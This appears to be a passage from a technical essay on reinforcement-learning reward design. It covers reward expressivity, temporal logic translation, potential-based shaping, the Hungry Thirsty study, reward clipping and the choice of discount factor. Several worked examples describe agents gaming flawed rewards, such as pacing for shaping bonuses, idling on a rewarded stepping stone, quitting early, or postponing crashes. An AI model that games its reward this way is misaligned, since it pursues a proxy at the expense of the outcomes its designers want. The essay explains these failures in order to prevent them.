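People may not need to read a whole reward function if a robot can point to the part it is unsure of. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee, and the robot either names the reward term it is unsure of, shows its behaviour, or gives no hint. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), some participants get an explanation that names the unclear term before they compare pairs of trajectories. Both studies test whether explanations improve teaching, so a regulator can't use either to judge whether the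 finished objective is legible.

Rewards are also easier to write for one situation at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people set four weights for a robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. They worked faster and wrote rewards that led to better behaviour when they set the weights separately for each environment than when they looked for one set that suited all of them.

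### What a reward for the current step cannot express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If it is true, no other form is necessary, though others may be more convenient. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that it holds exactly when the person's preferences satisfy the five axioms mentioned earlier. The reward in that result is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

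*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task that no such reward can express: always move in the same direction. Say a robot passes two junctions and turns left or right at each. Its owner accepts left-left and right-right, but not a mixture. For left-left to beat left-right, turning left at the second junction must earn more reward than turning right. For right-right to beat right-left, it must earn less. No numbers satisfy both conditions, and discounting doesn't help because it shrinks both rewards equally.

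The robot could easily do this task by turning left at every junction. But a reward function can't rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones unless the state at the second junction includes the first turn. If it does, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the second turn matches the first.

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. In a fixed environment, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each step. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality, and linear programming can efficiently check whether all the inequalities can hold together. Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and at nearly every setting they found some that no reward could express. They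 also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A parcel reward that is right for one building may therefore need rewriting for the next.

Recording more in the state doesn't solve every problem. Suppose the only way to the office is through the kitchen, and the owner lets the robot go through it on at most half of all days. Within that limit, the owner wants as many deliveries as possible. Policy A delivers on half of all days and policy B on every day. The owner prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the office closes on a random half of days, and the robot stays in its dock on those days under either policy. A then delivers on a quarter of all days and B on half. Both are within the limit, so the owner prefers B.

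No reward function can reproduce this reversal. If A beats B at first, a day in the dock must be worth more than a delivery through the kitchen, and adding equal numbers of dock days to both policies can't change that. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses an abstract version of this example to show that goals with a limit on an average can violate the axioms of expected utility. Such limits are realistic, since a regulator may well want to cap a collision rate. If the owner really has to meet a quota, a reward function alone will not express that, though one could argue that the owner's preferences are unreasonable because they depend on how often the office happens to be closed.

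### No form is both the most expressive and easy to optimise

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 forms. It counts one form as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines are at least as expressive as Markov rewards, because a reward machine with one stage is an ordinary Markov reward function. Reward machines and temporal logic can each produce some rankings that the other cannot.

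A logic formula gives each drive either 1 or 0, so it can't rank the three drives from earlier. At least two of success, idle and crash must tie. Reward machines can't match the way logic handles "eventually". Suppose a robot leaves its dock with some small probability at each step and then always delivers. However small that probability is, the robot is certain to deliver eventually, so the formula gives it a score of 1. If the probability is zero, the score drops to 0. A discounted return can't jump like this because it changes smoothly with the policy.

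The most expressive form is a direct ranking of every policy, which covers every possible objective by definition. But ten states and four actions already allow over a million policies, not counting those that choose actions at random, so nobody could write or read the full ranking.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no form is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. They prove their results about expressiveness, but they did not study how hard each form is to optimise and only suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Their results assume that the agent chooses its actions from the current state alone, though they say many of them carry over to agents that use the history.

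### Turning the other forms back into reward

Most RL algorithms need a reward for each step, so designers who choose another form usually have to translate it.

With a reward machine, the designer adds the machine's current stage to the agent's state. The stage records what matters about the past, so the reward depends only on the current step. The stages can also speed up learning. Camacho and colleagues tested an algorithm that uses each step to update its value estimates for all the stages, and it learned much faster than standard Q-learning in three simulated environments.

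Camacho and colleagues convert each temporal logic formula into an automaton, then combine the automata into one reward machine. The number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, although they report that existing tools work well in practice. Combining the automata multiplies their sizes, so five rules with four states each can produce a machine with 1,024 states. A stakeholder would do better to read the five rules, but then has to trust the software that translated them.

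This translation works for formulas that a finite run can settle. Formulas with no time limit are harder to translate. Suppose the parcel robot can either take a lift, which half the time gets it to the office at once and otherwise jams permanently, or wait at a door that opens with a small fixed probability at each step. Under "eventually deliver", the door is the better choice because it is certain to open eventually. Under a reward of 1 on delivery with γ = 0.99, the lift is better if the door's chance of opening is below about 1% per step. A larger γ lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Jothimurugan and colleagues use an example like this to show that, for some formulas, no reward function and discount factor chosen without knowing the environment will always lead to the right policy.

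The formula may not be right here, though. If the door opens once in a million steps, few owners would want the robot to wait. They probably meant "deliver by five o'clock", and a deadline also makes the translation exact. The reward at the deadline is 1 if the run satisfied the formula and 0 if it didn't. With a deadline of 500 steps, a door that opens with probability 1 in 1,000 per step has about a 39% chance of opening in time, so the robot should take the lift. At 1 in 100 the chance is about 99%, so it should wait. Deadlines also help with learning guarantees. Without one, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy within a number of trials fixed in advance, because no such number can rule out a door that opens extremely rarely.

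A designer can make mistakes even with goals, which look like the easiest form to translate. Rani and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for ending the task when the goal facts are true, but their formula adds a separate reward for each true fact. In the parcel task, "the robot has not entered the kitchen" is true from the start, so the robot can quit immediately and receive a reward of 1. If delivery takes ten steps and γ = 0.9, doing the job properly is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the best policy is to quit. Rewarding the agent only when all the facts are true removes the problem.

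A reward machine is worth the extra work when the value of a step depends on earlier steps and the designer can describe the relevant history in a few named stages. Temporal logic suits rules that people already state with words like "always" and "until", provided there is a deadline and only pass or fail matters. When people have to trade one outcome against another or accept some risk, the objective needs numbers somewhere, and it is better to make them explicit. In every case the agent will optimise the translated reward, so the designer should work out its returns by hand for a few runs, including one where the robot does nothing.

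## Keeping the objective apart from aids to learning

Many of the reward terms criticised so far, such as those for staying in the centre of a lane, are hints that designers add because an agent can take a very long time to learn from outcomes alone. But the agent maximises the sum of all its rewards, so a hint can change the objective as well as the speed of learning.

### Why outcomes alone can be hard to learn from

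Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, study a corridor of 60 cells where the agent starts at the left end and the goal is at the right. Each action moves the agent one cell left or right. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Until the agent first gets there, every action earns 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer right to left. Wandering at random, it needs about 3,500 steps on average to reach the goal 59 cells away. In some environments, the learning time grows exponentially with the number of states.

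A reward of −1 per step is much easier for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. If all the estimates start at 0, any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the actions it hasn't tried, so the agent keeps exploring. Both rewards make walking right the best policy, so here the choice between them affects only the speed of learning.

Rewarding progress is a common way to speed up learning, but it can slow learning down. Sowerby and colleagues started with a reward of −1 per step and 1 at the goal, then made every third cell a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1. The agent learned more slowly than it had without subgoals. Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal did speed up learning.

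### How a hint changes the ranking

In the gridworld, the true reward is −1 per step and the agent starts four cells from the goal. The table shows how different hints added by a designer change the returns of four trajectories.

| Reward per step | Straight to the goal (4 steps) | Three bumps into a wall, then to the goal (7 steps) | Two steps away, then to the goal (8 steps) | Ten steps forward and back |
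|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −7 | −8 | −10, not yet arrived |
| −1, plus 1 for a step towards the goal | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5, not yet arrived |
| −1, plus 3 for a step towards the goal | 8 | 5 | 10 | 5, not yet arrived |
| −1, plus 1 for a step towards the goal and minus 1 for a step away | 0 | −3 | −4 | −10, not yet arrived |

A hint of 1 reproduces the third gridworld reward from earlier, which gives the right best policy but misranks some slower routes. With a hint of 3, backing away first scores higher than going straight to the goal, because the agent then takes more steps towards it. Pacing back and forth scores higher still, since each pair of steps earns a point and the agent can go on forever. The hint in the last row also penalizes steps away from the goal, and it preserves the true ranking.

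Even a small reward for an intermediate step can make an agent perform very badly under the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this with a three-state environment. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0, until it gets a chance to move on. It then passes through a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point, and reaches a prize before returning to the common state. Say the prize is worth 100 points and a round trip takes about 100 steps, so the best policy averages about 1 point per step. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 5 points for being on the stepping stone, because it leads to the prize. The agent can stay there and collect 5 points at every step, so it never goes on to the prize. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible average in this environment.

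Marklund and colleagues chose the example to be sensitive, with a large prize that the agent can't reach often and a stepping stone that is always available. They expect the same problem in more complex environments with these two features, but have not proved a general result.

### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids these problems, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

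F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses that reward when it leaves. In the last row of the table, γ = 1 and the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal.

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way. The gridworld's starting potential is −4, so every trajectory that reaches the goal gains 4 points.

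Adding the same amount to every return doesn't change the ranking of trajectories with the same start, or of gambles over them. An objective that was aligned without the hint is therefore still aligned with it.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, goes through their proof for individual decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. The hint changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action doesn't change. The same subtraction applies to the expected return of any other policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

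The ideal potential is V(s), the best expected return from each state. With it, the expected shaped reward is always 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew V would already have solved the task, but an estimate can help. Ng and colleagues used a grid where a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step, so they estimated V as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

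The disaster Marklund and colleagues describe comes from mixing V itself into the reward, so that the agent is rewarded for being in a promising state. Potential-based shaping rewards only the change in V. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests hints for humanoid robots, draws the same distinction between rewarding a good state and rewarding improvement.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other hint that depends only on the current step may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that people sometimes misread this as ruling out all other useful hints. In the gridworld, for example, adding 1 for each step towards the goal happens to leave the best policy unchanged, but the designer can only know that by checking that particular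 environment.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The cancellation leaves one term at the end of each trajectory, and designers can easily forget it. In the example of the three drives, the returns are 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the potential is 120 times the fraction of the route covered, a car that crashes halfway ends with a potential of 60. Its return is then −50 + 60 = 10, which puts the crash above staying parked. Setting the potential to 0 at every ending fixes this, because the step into the crash then subtracts the 60 points and the return is −50 again. The potential also has to be 0 when an episode ends because time runs out.

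The hint must also use the same discount factor as the return, or the terms won't cancel. For tasks that never end, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, so that the leftover term shrinks to zero. For undiscounted tasks, Klassen lists the condition that every policy eventually reaches an end state. The gridworld doesn't meet this condition because an agent can pace forever, though it still loses 2 points per lap with or without the hint.

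Some designers update the potential during training as they learn more about which states are promising. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms still cancel if each step subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the new potential of the state it enters. But many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program recalculates only one of the two potentials for a stored step, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential is valid at that moment, but each update then slightly changes the agent's learning problem.

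The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma summarises a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora showing that, for simple Q-learning with a table of estimates, shaping has the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ(s) instead of 0, provided the agent picks actions by comparing estimates within a state. A potential is therefore an initial guess at the values, and a bad guess can slow learning. Knox notes that Sutton and Barto recommend putting such knowledge in the initial policy or values, which leaves the reward unchanged.

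Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential depends on the initial estimates and the size of the true rewards. They increase this benefit by adding a constant to the potential. With γ = 0.99, raising every potential by 100 lowers the reward by 1 on each step that doesn't end the episode, since 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1. The ranking stays the same, but actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, which encourages the agent to explore.

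The theorem concerns which policies are best, but in practice a neural network may find only some of them, and shaping can change which ones it finds. Knox says that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions and that even the safe methods remain controversial.

### Two functions and two plots

Knox advises writing an aligned reward function without hints, then adding a second function for hints only if the agent needs them. The agent trains on the sum of the two, but the designer judges it by the first alone. The designer can sort the terms by imagining an agent that already knows how to do the task. Any term that would serve no purpose for that agent belongs in the second function.

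Knox also recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return separately during training. If both rise, the hints are probably helping. If the shaped return rises while the true return stalls or falls, the agent is collecting hints instead of doing the task. A single combined curve would hide this. For example, when the Roach driving agent stayed put, a separate curve for distance covered would have been flat.

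The two plots can't reveal a mistake in the true reward. They are also of little use early in training if the true reward is so rare that its curve stays at 0. Still, a second sum takes almost no extra computation.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) shows why the separation is useful in research. The experiment measures the effect of a deliberate gap between a flawed reward and the true one. The agent also needed hints about position, so the designers made the hints potential-based to avoid a second gap that would confound the measurement.

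Designers can also phase hints out over training, so that the agent ends up learning from the true reward alone. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar approach to collisions, in which the true reward includes the full crash penalty, but training starts with a fraction of it and raises it as the agent improves. CaRL, by contrast, keeps the penalty small throughout. Once the penalty reaches its full value, the agent is training on the true reward, but it still needs enough training at that value to unlearn its earlier habits.

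Few designers of driving agents seem to have kept shaping separate from the true reward. In their review of published driving rewards, Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 papers used shaping and that 2 more arguably did. They examined 8 of the 13 in detail. None of the 8 separated the shaping from the true reward, used a recognised safe shaping method or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and one of those mentioned a downside. Only three reported the return, so readers of most of the papers can't tell whether frequent collisions came from a weak algorithm or from the reward.

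These counts involve some judgement, because readers have to infer which terms are hints when a paper never states its true objective. It is harder to dispute that none of the papers states a separation between the objective and the hints. The papers all date from before mid-2021.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Hints often enter a reward function through trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the previous year. Twenty-two worked by trial and error, and fifteen said they had shaped the reward. Eighteen judged the reward function by watching a trained agent, while only two scored example trajectories. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent's performance levelled off too low, and seven because they saw the agent exploit a loophole.

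A sample of 24 volunteers can't establish how common the practice is across the field. But the result is consistent with the driving review, where all eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues object that designing a reward by trial and error adjusts the problem to suit one attempted solution. A reward tuned on short training runs may fail on long ones. If researchers use it to compare algorithms, the comparison favours the algorithm they tuned it on. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate hint function, and when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is. For example, a passenger who finds a technically perfect ride nauseating has learned something about the objective, and the reward should change to match.

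### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues tested whether rewards become tied to one learner. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

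A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Booth and colleagues built 5,196 such functions, leaving out some that were obviously wrong, and trained ten Q-learning agents on each under several settings. They also trained agents with four algorithms on 107 functions that people had written. They ranked the functions by the true score that agents accumulated during training and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

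| What differed between the two rankings | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (0.99, 0.8 or 0.5) | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate (0.25 or 0.05) | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm: PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm: the five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 have a τ of 0.07, which means they agree on about 53.5% of pairs (ignoring ties), barely more than the 50% expected by chance. In one of the larger reversals, a reward function produced between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training at γ = 0.99, but between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. Booth and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 further runs at each setting.

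The low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Averages over ten agents are noisy, and noise pushes τ towards 0 even when the underlying rankings agree. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy scores best under a reward function, so the rows where it changes mix faults in the objective with differences in learning.

In this task, a plain objective was often a better choice than a tuned one. The best function at γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step. This is the true score multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted per step. Because every episode has 200 steps, it ranks policies exactly as the true score does. In the retests it did about as well as the best function at γ = 0.5 and clearly better than the best at γ = 0.8, though it did worse than another function at the higher learning rate. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the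 107 functions was the true score itself.

#### What the participants did

Booth and colleagues then gave each of 30 people an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The participants came from four US research universities and included 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Passing a course that covered RL in depth was enough to count as an "expert". Each participant received $40, plus a $10 bonus for training one of the ten best agents.

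All the available algorithms could learn from the true score, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different functions on average. The headline results need some unpacking:

| Finding | Count | How Booth and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 83% wrote a reward that worked in the easy layouts | 25 of 30 | Its best policy matched the true score's best policy with food and water in adjacent corners |
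| 53% wrote a reward that failed in the hard layouts | 16 of 30 | The same test with food and water in opposite corners |
| 68% overfitted the reward | 15 of 22 | A function they had tried and rejected did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms |
| 83% ranked states by how good they were | Most of 30 | Remarks made while working |
| 30% considered how rewards add up | A minority of 30 | Remarks made while working |

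The 53% is the most reliable figure because it comes from computing the best policy for each reward, so it doesn't depend on how well any agent learned. Eight of the first 12 participants failed on a larger grid, where opposite corners were 16 steps apart, and 8 of the other 18 failed on a smaller grid, where they were 9 steps apart.

One participant in the smaller group gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. An agent at the water can collect 0.5 on most steps by staying there and drinking. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty. Even if it succeeds, it gains roughly nothing overall, because it earns an extra 0.5 on each of about ten steps of eating and loses about as much walking back thirsty. So the best policy is to stay at the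 water and go hungry. The same participant had warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent stay at the water.

That case also shows why the groups in the last two rows of the table overlap. The percentages add up to more than 100, so some people both ranked states and thought about sums. Some of the 83% therefore did consider the return, but most didn't mention it, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

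The 68% figure is weaker. It leaves out participants who tried only one function or whose final reward failed even in the easy layouts. "Clearly better" means a gain of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode, and reaching that with any one of the three algorithms counts. Booth and colleagues also discarded the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the test doesn't show that the final rewards were better suited to those algorithms and settings. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 46% (11 of 24).

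All of this comes from one toy task with a known true score. Real designers have more time and know their own problems better, but those problems are much harder, and many have no agreed score to check against.

### Clipping and rescaling

Many RL programs change even a carefully written reward before the agent learns from it, because very large or variable values make learning unstable. One method is clipping, which replaces any value outside a range with the nearest limit.

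Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If staying parked is worth 0, this objective favours driving only when the risk of a collision is below about one in a million. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes the collision penalty to −1, so driving becomes worthwhile at any risk below one in two, although the published reward function would still look extremely cautious.

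Clipping can also break potential-based shaping. Suppose the potential is an agent's height on a staircase. The agent gains 1 point for each of the five stairs it climbs, then loses 5 when it jumps off, so a full lap earns nothing. Clipping reduces the loss to 1 point, so each lap earns 4.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safe because it doesn't change any rankings. A designer could divide Knox's two rewards by a million instead of clipping them, but the reward for arriving would then be 0.000001, which may be too small to have much effect on a neural network's learning. Subtracting a constant is riskier because it can change rankings when trajectories differ in length, as they do in the gridworld. Some programs subtract the average reward, which is −1 in the gridworld. Every step would then score 0, so reaching the goal would score no better than never reaching it.

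*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes a pipeline with several of these steps. For one set of agents that defend a simulated computer network, the designers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the task reward over ten warm-up episodes, use these to normalise the reward, and clip the result. They then add λ points whenever an action improves a chosen security property, such as confidentiality. A λ of 0.5 is worth 1 point of the original reward if the standard deviation is 2, but 10 points if it is 20, so λ alone doesn't show how large the bonus is relative to the original reward. The designers call the bonus reward shaping, but it rewards something they want, so under Knox's division it would belong in the true reward.

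The simplest safeguard is to calculate the true return from the unprocessed rewards. It also helps to calculate the returns of a few trajectories, including one with a bad accident, from the processed rewards and check that the trajectories are still ranked correctly.

### When some tuning to the learner is unavoidable

A designer could reply that a perfect objective is useless if no agent can learn from it, and Sowerby and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, and found about 5,000 whose best policy was the one they wanted. Q-learning learned that policy much faster with some of these than with others, so someone has to choose among them, and the choice depends on the learner.

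The argument is right about learning speed, but it doesn't justify changing the objective. Sowerby and colleagues count a reward function as correct if it has the right best policy in one environment. Two such functions can rank the other policies differently, or have different best policies in another environment. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 per step both favour the direct route along a safe corridor. If there is also a shortcut that sometimes kills the agent and ends the episode, and rewards are not discounted, the goal reward favours the safe route, but the step penalty may favour the shortcut because dying early also stops the penalties.

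Designers therefore have reason to try the least risky aids first. Better starting policies and estimates don't change the reward, and potential-based hints preserve its ranking of policies if the conditions hold. If neither is enough, an improvised hint may be worth the risk, as long as the designer selects it by the true return and phases it out before training ends. Testing the final agent in layouts it didn't train on would catch faults like those in the Hungry Thirsty study. Researchers who compare algorithms should also tune the hints separately for each algorithm, with the same effort, and score all the algorithms on the same true reward.

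The separation is hardest to maintain in fields like driving, where people have not agreed on a true reward. Even a provisional one is useful, because any later change to it is then a visible decision about what people want. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, and point out that the discount factor needs the same treatment.

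## Setting the discount rate

Most RL programs contain two discount factors, and papers tend to write both as γ. The problem discount is part of the objective and sets how much later rewards count when people score a policy. The algorithm discount is a setting of the learner, like its learning rate. Knox reports that the algorithm discount is no larger than the problem discount, and usually at most 0.99 in papers that use neural networks. Lowering the algorithm discount makes learning more stable, but moves what the algorithm optimises further from the objective.

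A report needs to state both the discount factor and the reason for choosing it. If a paper states only that γ = 0.99, readers can't tell whether the designers wanted later rewards to count for less or just wanted training to be stable. Knox and colleagues treat a missing discount factor, step length or termination rule as a warning that the designers may not have thought the problem through.

The distinction matters because the discount factor can change which policy is best. Knox gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops, each two steps long. The left loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Always going left returns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right returns 2γ/(1 − γ²). With the same reward function, the right loop is therefore better when γ is above 0.5 and the left loop is better when γ is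 below 0.5, even though the right loop gives twice as much reward per lap.

### How far ahead the agent looks

A discount factor such as 0.99 looks close to 1, so people easily overestimate how far ahead it reaches. Knox recommends calculating how long it takes for a reward to shrink to 10% of its value:

time to 10% = (log 0.1 / log γ) × step length

Driving agents often use steps of 0.1 seconds. The table gives the results for that step length, along with the times to 1% and 0.1%.

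| γ | Time to 10% | Time to 1% | Time to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 s | 4.4 s | 6.6 s |
| 0.99 | 23 s | 46 s | 69 s |
| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s | 690 s |

Dividing 1 − γ by ten makes the horizon about ten times longer. The influence of future events fades gradually with distance, but at γ = 0.99 an event a minute away has almost no influence on what the agent does now.

Suppose a drive lasts ten minutes, with ten time steps per second, and the objective gives 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. At γ = 0.99, success is worth less than 10⁻²⁵ points at the start, so a penalty of a millionth of a point for pulling out of the parking space would be enough to keep the car parked. Discounting also shrinks the crash penalty, to about 2.5 points for a crash 30 seconds away and 0.12 for one a minute away. The objective therefore gives the agent a large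 reward for postponing a crash it could have avoided.

The same γ gives a different horizon in seconds when the step length changes. *Stabilization Learning* (2026), which connects RL with control theory, writes the discount factor as γ = e^(−β), where β is the discount rate per unit of time. For steps of length Δ, this becomes γ = e^(−βΔ). If engineers halve the step from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds and leave γ at 0.99, the time it takes for a reward's weight to fall to 10% drops from 23 seconds to 11.5. To keep the horizon the same in seconds, they have to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. They also have to halve any reward that accrues per step, such as −1 for each step of delay, to keep the reward per second the same.

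Small differences in γ matter more as it approaches 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, perpetual reward by more than 10%. The value rises from 100 times the reward to 111 times. Stakeholders can discuss "an event 23 seconds away counts for a tenth" much more easily than the third decimal place of γ.

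### Should tasks that end have a discount?

Knox advises against discounting in episodic tasks, which are tasks that end. People don't seem to value outcomes with a constant discount per step, so a discount probably makes the objective less aligned. Discounting also makes the return harder to interpret. With −1 per step and no discount, a return of −300 means the trip took 300 steps. With γ = 0.99, the same trip scores about −95, and a trip twice as long scores about −99.8.

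A discount can even make never reaching the goal the best policy. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six cells in a row and a goal at the far end. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying in the first cell costs 1 per step. Without a discount, reaching the goal costs 15, while the cost of staying put grows without limit. At γ = 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying put forever costs 10. Staying put is then the best policy, and remains so until γ reaches about 0.92.

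One of the three main arguments for discounting anyway is that it keeps the sum of rewards finite. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. This is a good reason to discount in tasks that never end, but an episode with a fixed maximum length already has a finite return.

Discounting also steadies learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that discounting makes the standard update a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the difference between any two sets of value estimates, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 10 points, they differ by at most 9.9 after one update at γ = 0.99. Without a discount, the gap may not shrink at all. This is a strong reason to use an algorithm discount, but not a reason to score the finished policy the same way.

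The third argument is that a discount can represent a real chance that the task will end early. If the task has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives it. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) consider the risk of never collecting a reward the most important source of discounting across biology, economics and machine learning.

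If γ is justified as the chance of surviving each step, the hazard rate it implies should match a real one, and the usual values of γ are far off. With steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.99 implies a 1% chance of stopping at each step, or about ten seconds of driving on average. A car that breaks down once in 1,000 hours would justify a γ of about 0.99999997. Tannira and Bettencourt report a similar mismatch in people and animals, where mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those researchers measure. It is clearer to simulate a real hazard as an event that ends the episode.

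Some designers discount because they want speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discount to shorten a model's reasoning, and proves in a small example that, above some threshold, the best policy is the shortest of the most accurate ones. Below the threshold, a less accurate policy can score higher. Suppose one policy always answers correctly and takes three or four steps with equal probability, while another takes two steps and is right 90% of the time. The accurate policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.93. A designer could get a similar effect from an undiscounted reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a fixed penalty per step. The accurate policy then scores higher if the penalty is below about 0.067. This penalty is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.067 makes each step saved worth 6.7 percentage points of accuracy.

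### The gap between discounted and total reward

If designers define the problem without a discount but train the agent with one, the agent may learn the best policy for the discounted score instead of the intended one. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows how bad this can get, using an agent that starts in state 1 and loses 1 point by moving to state 2. From there it can either finish, losing another point, or gain γ points by returning to state 1.

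Finishing directly has a total return of −2. Cycling forever loses 1 − γ points per lap, so its total return falls without limit. However, the policy with the worst total return has the best discounted return. Finishing directly has a discounted return of −1 − γ, while cycling has −1, because each reward for going back exactly cancels the discounted cost of the next move to state 2.

Yin and colleagues stress that this holds however close γ is to 1. But that is only because the reward for going back is itself γ, so changing the discount also changes the task. If that reward stays fixed at 0.99, finishing becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.997. In practice, though, designers rarely know in advance how large γ has to be.

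They also prove an upper limit on how much total return a policy trained with a discount can lose. Better training shrinks two of its three terms. Training cannot reduce the third, which is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible trajectory. For episodes of up to 1,000 steps, that product is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 1 at γ = 0.999. This is a worst-case limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

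Raising the algorithm discount can also hurt performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs so that the search finishes sooner. The agents learned most steadily at γ = 0.99, and larger discount factors tended to produce slower searches. The problem discount was 1, because total running time is undiscounted, but the best algorithm discount was lower, so using two different values makes sense in cases like this.

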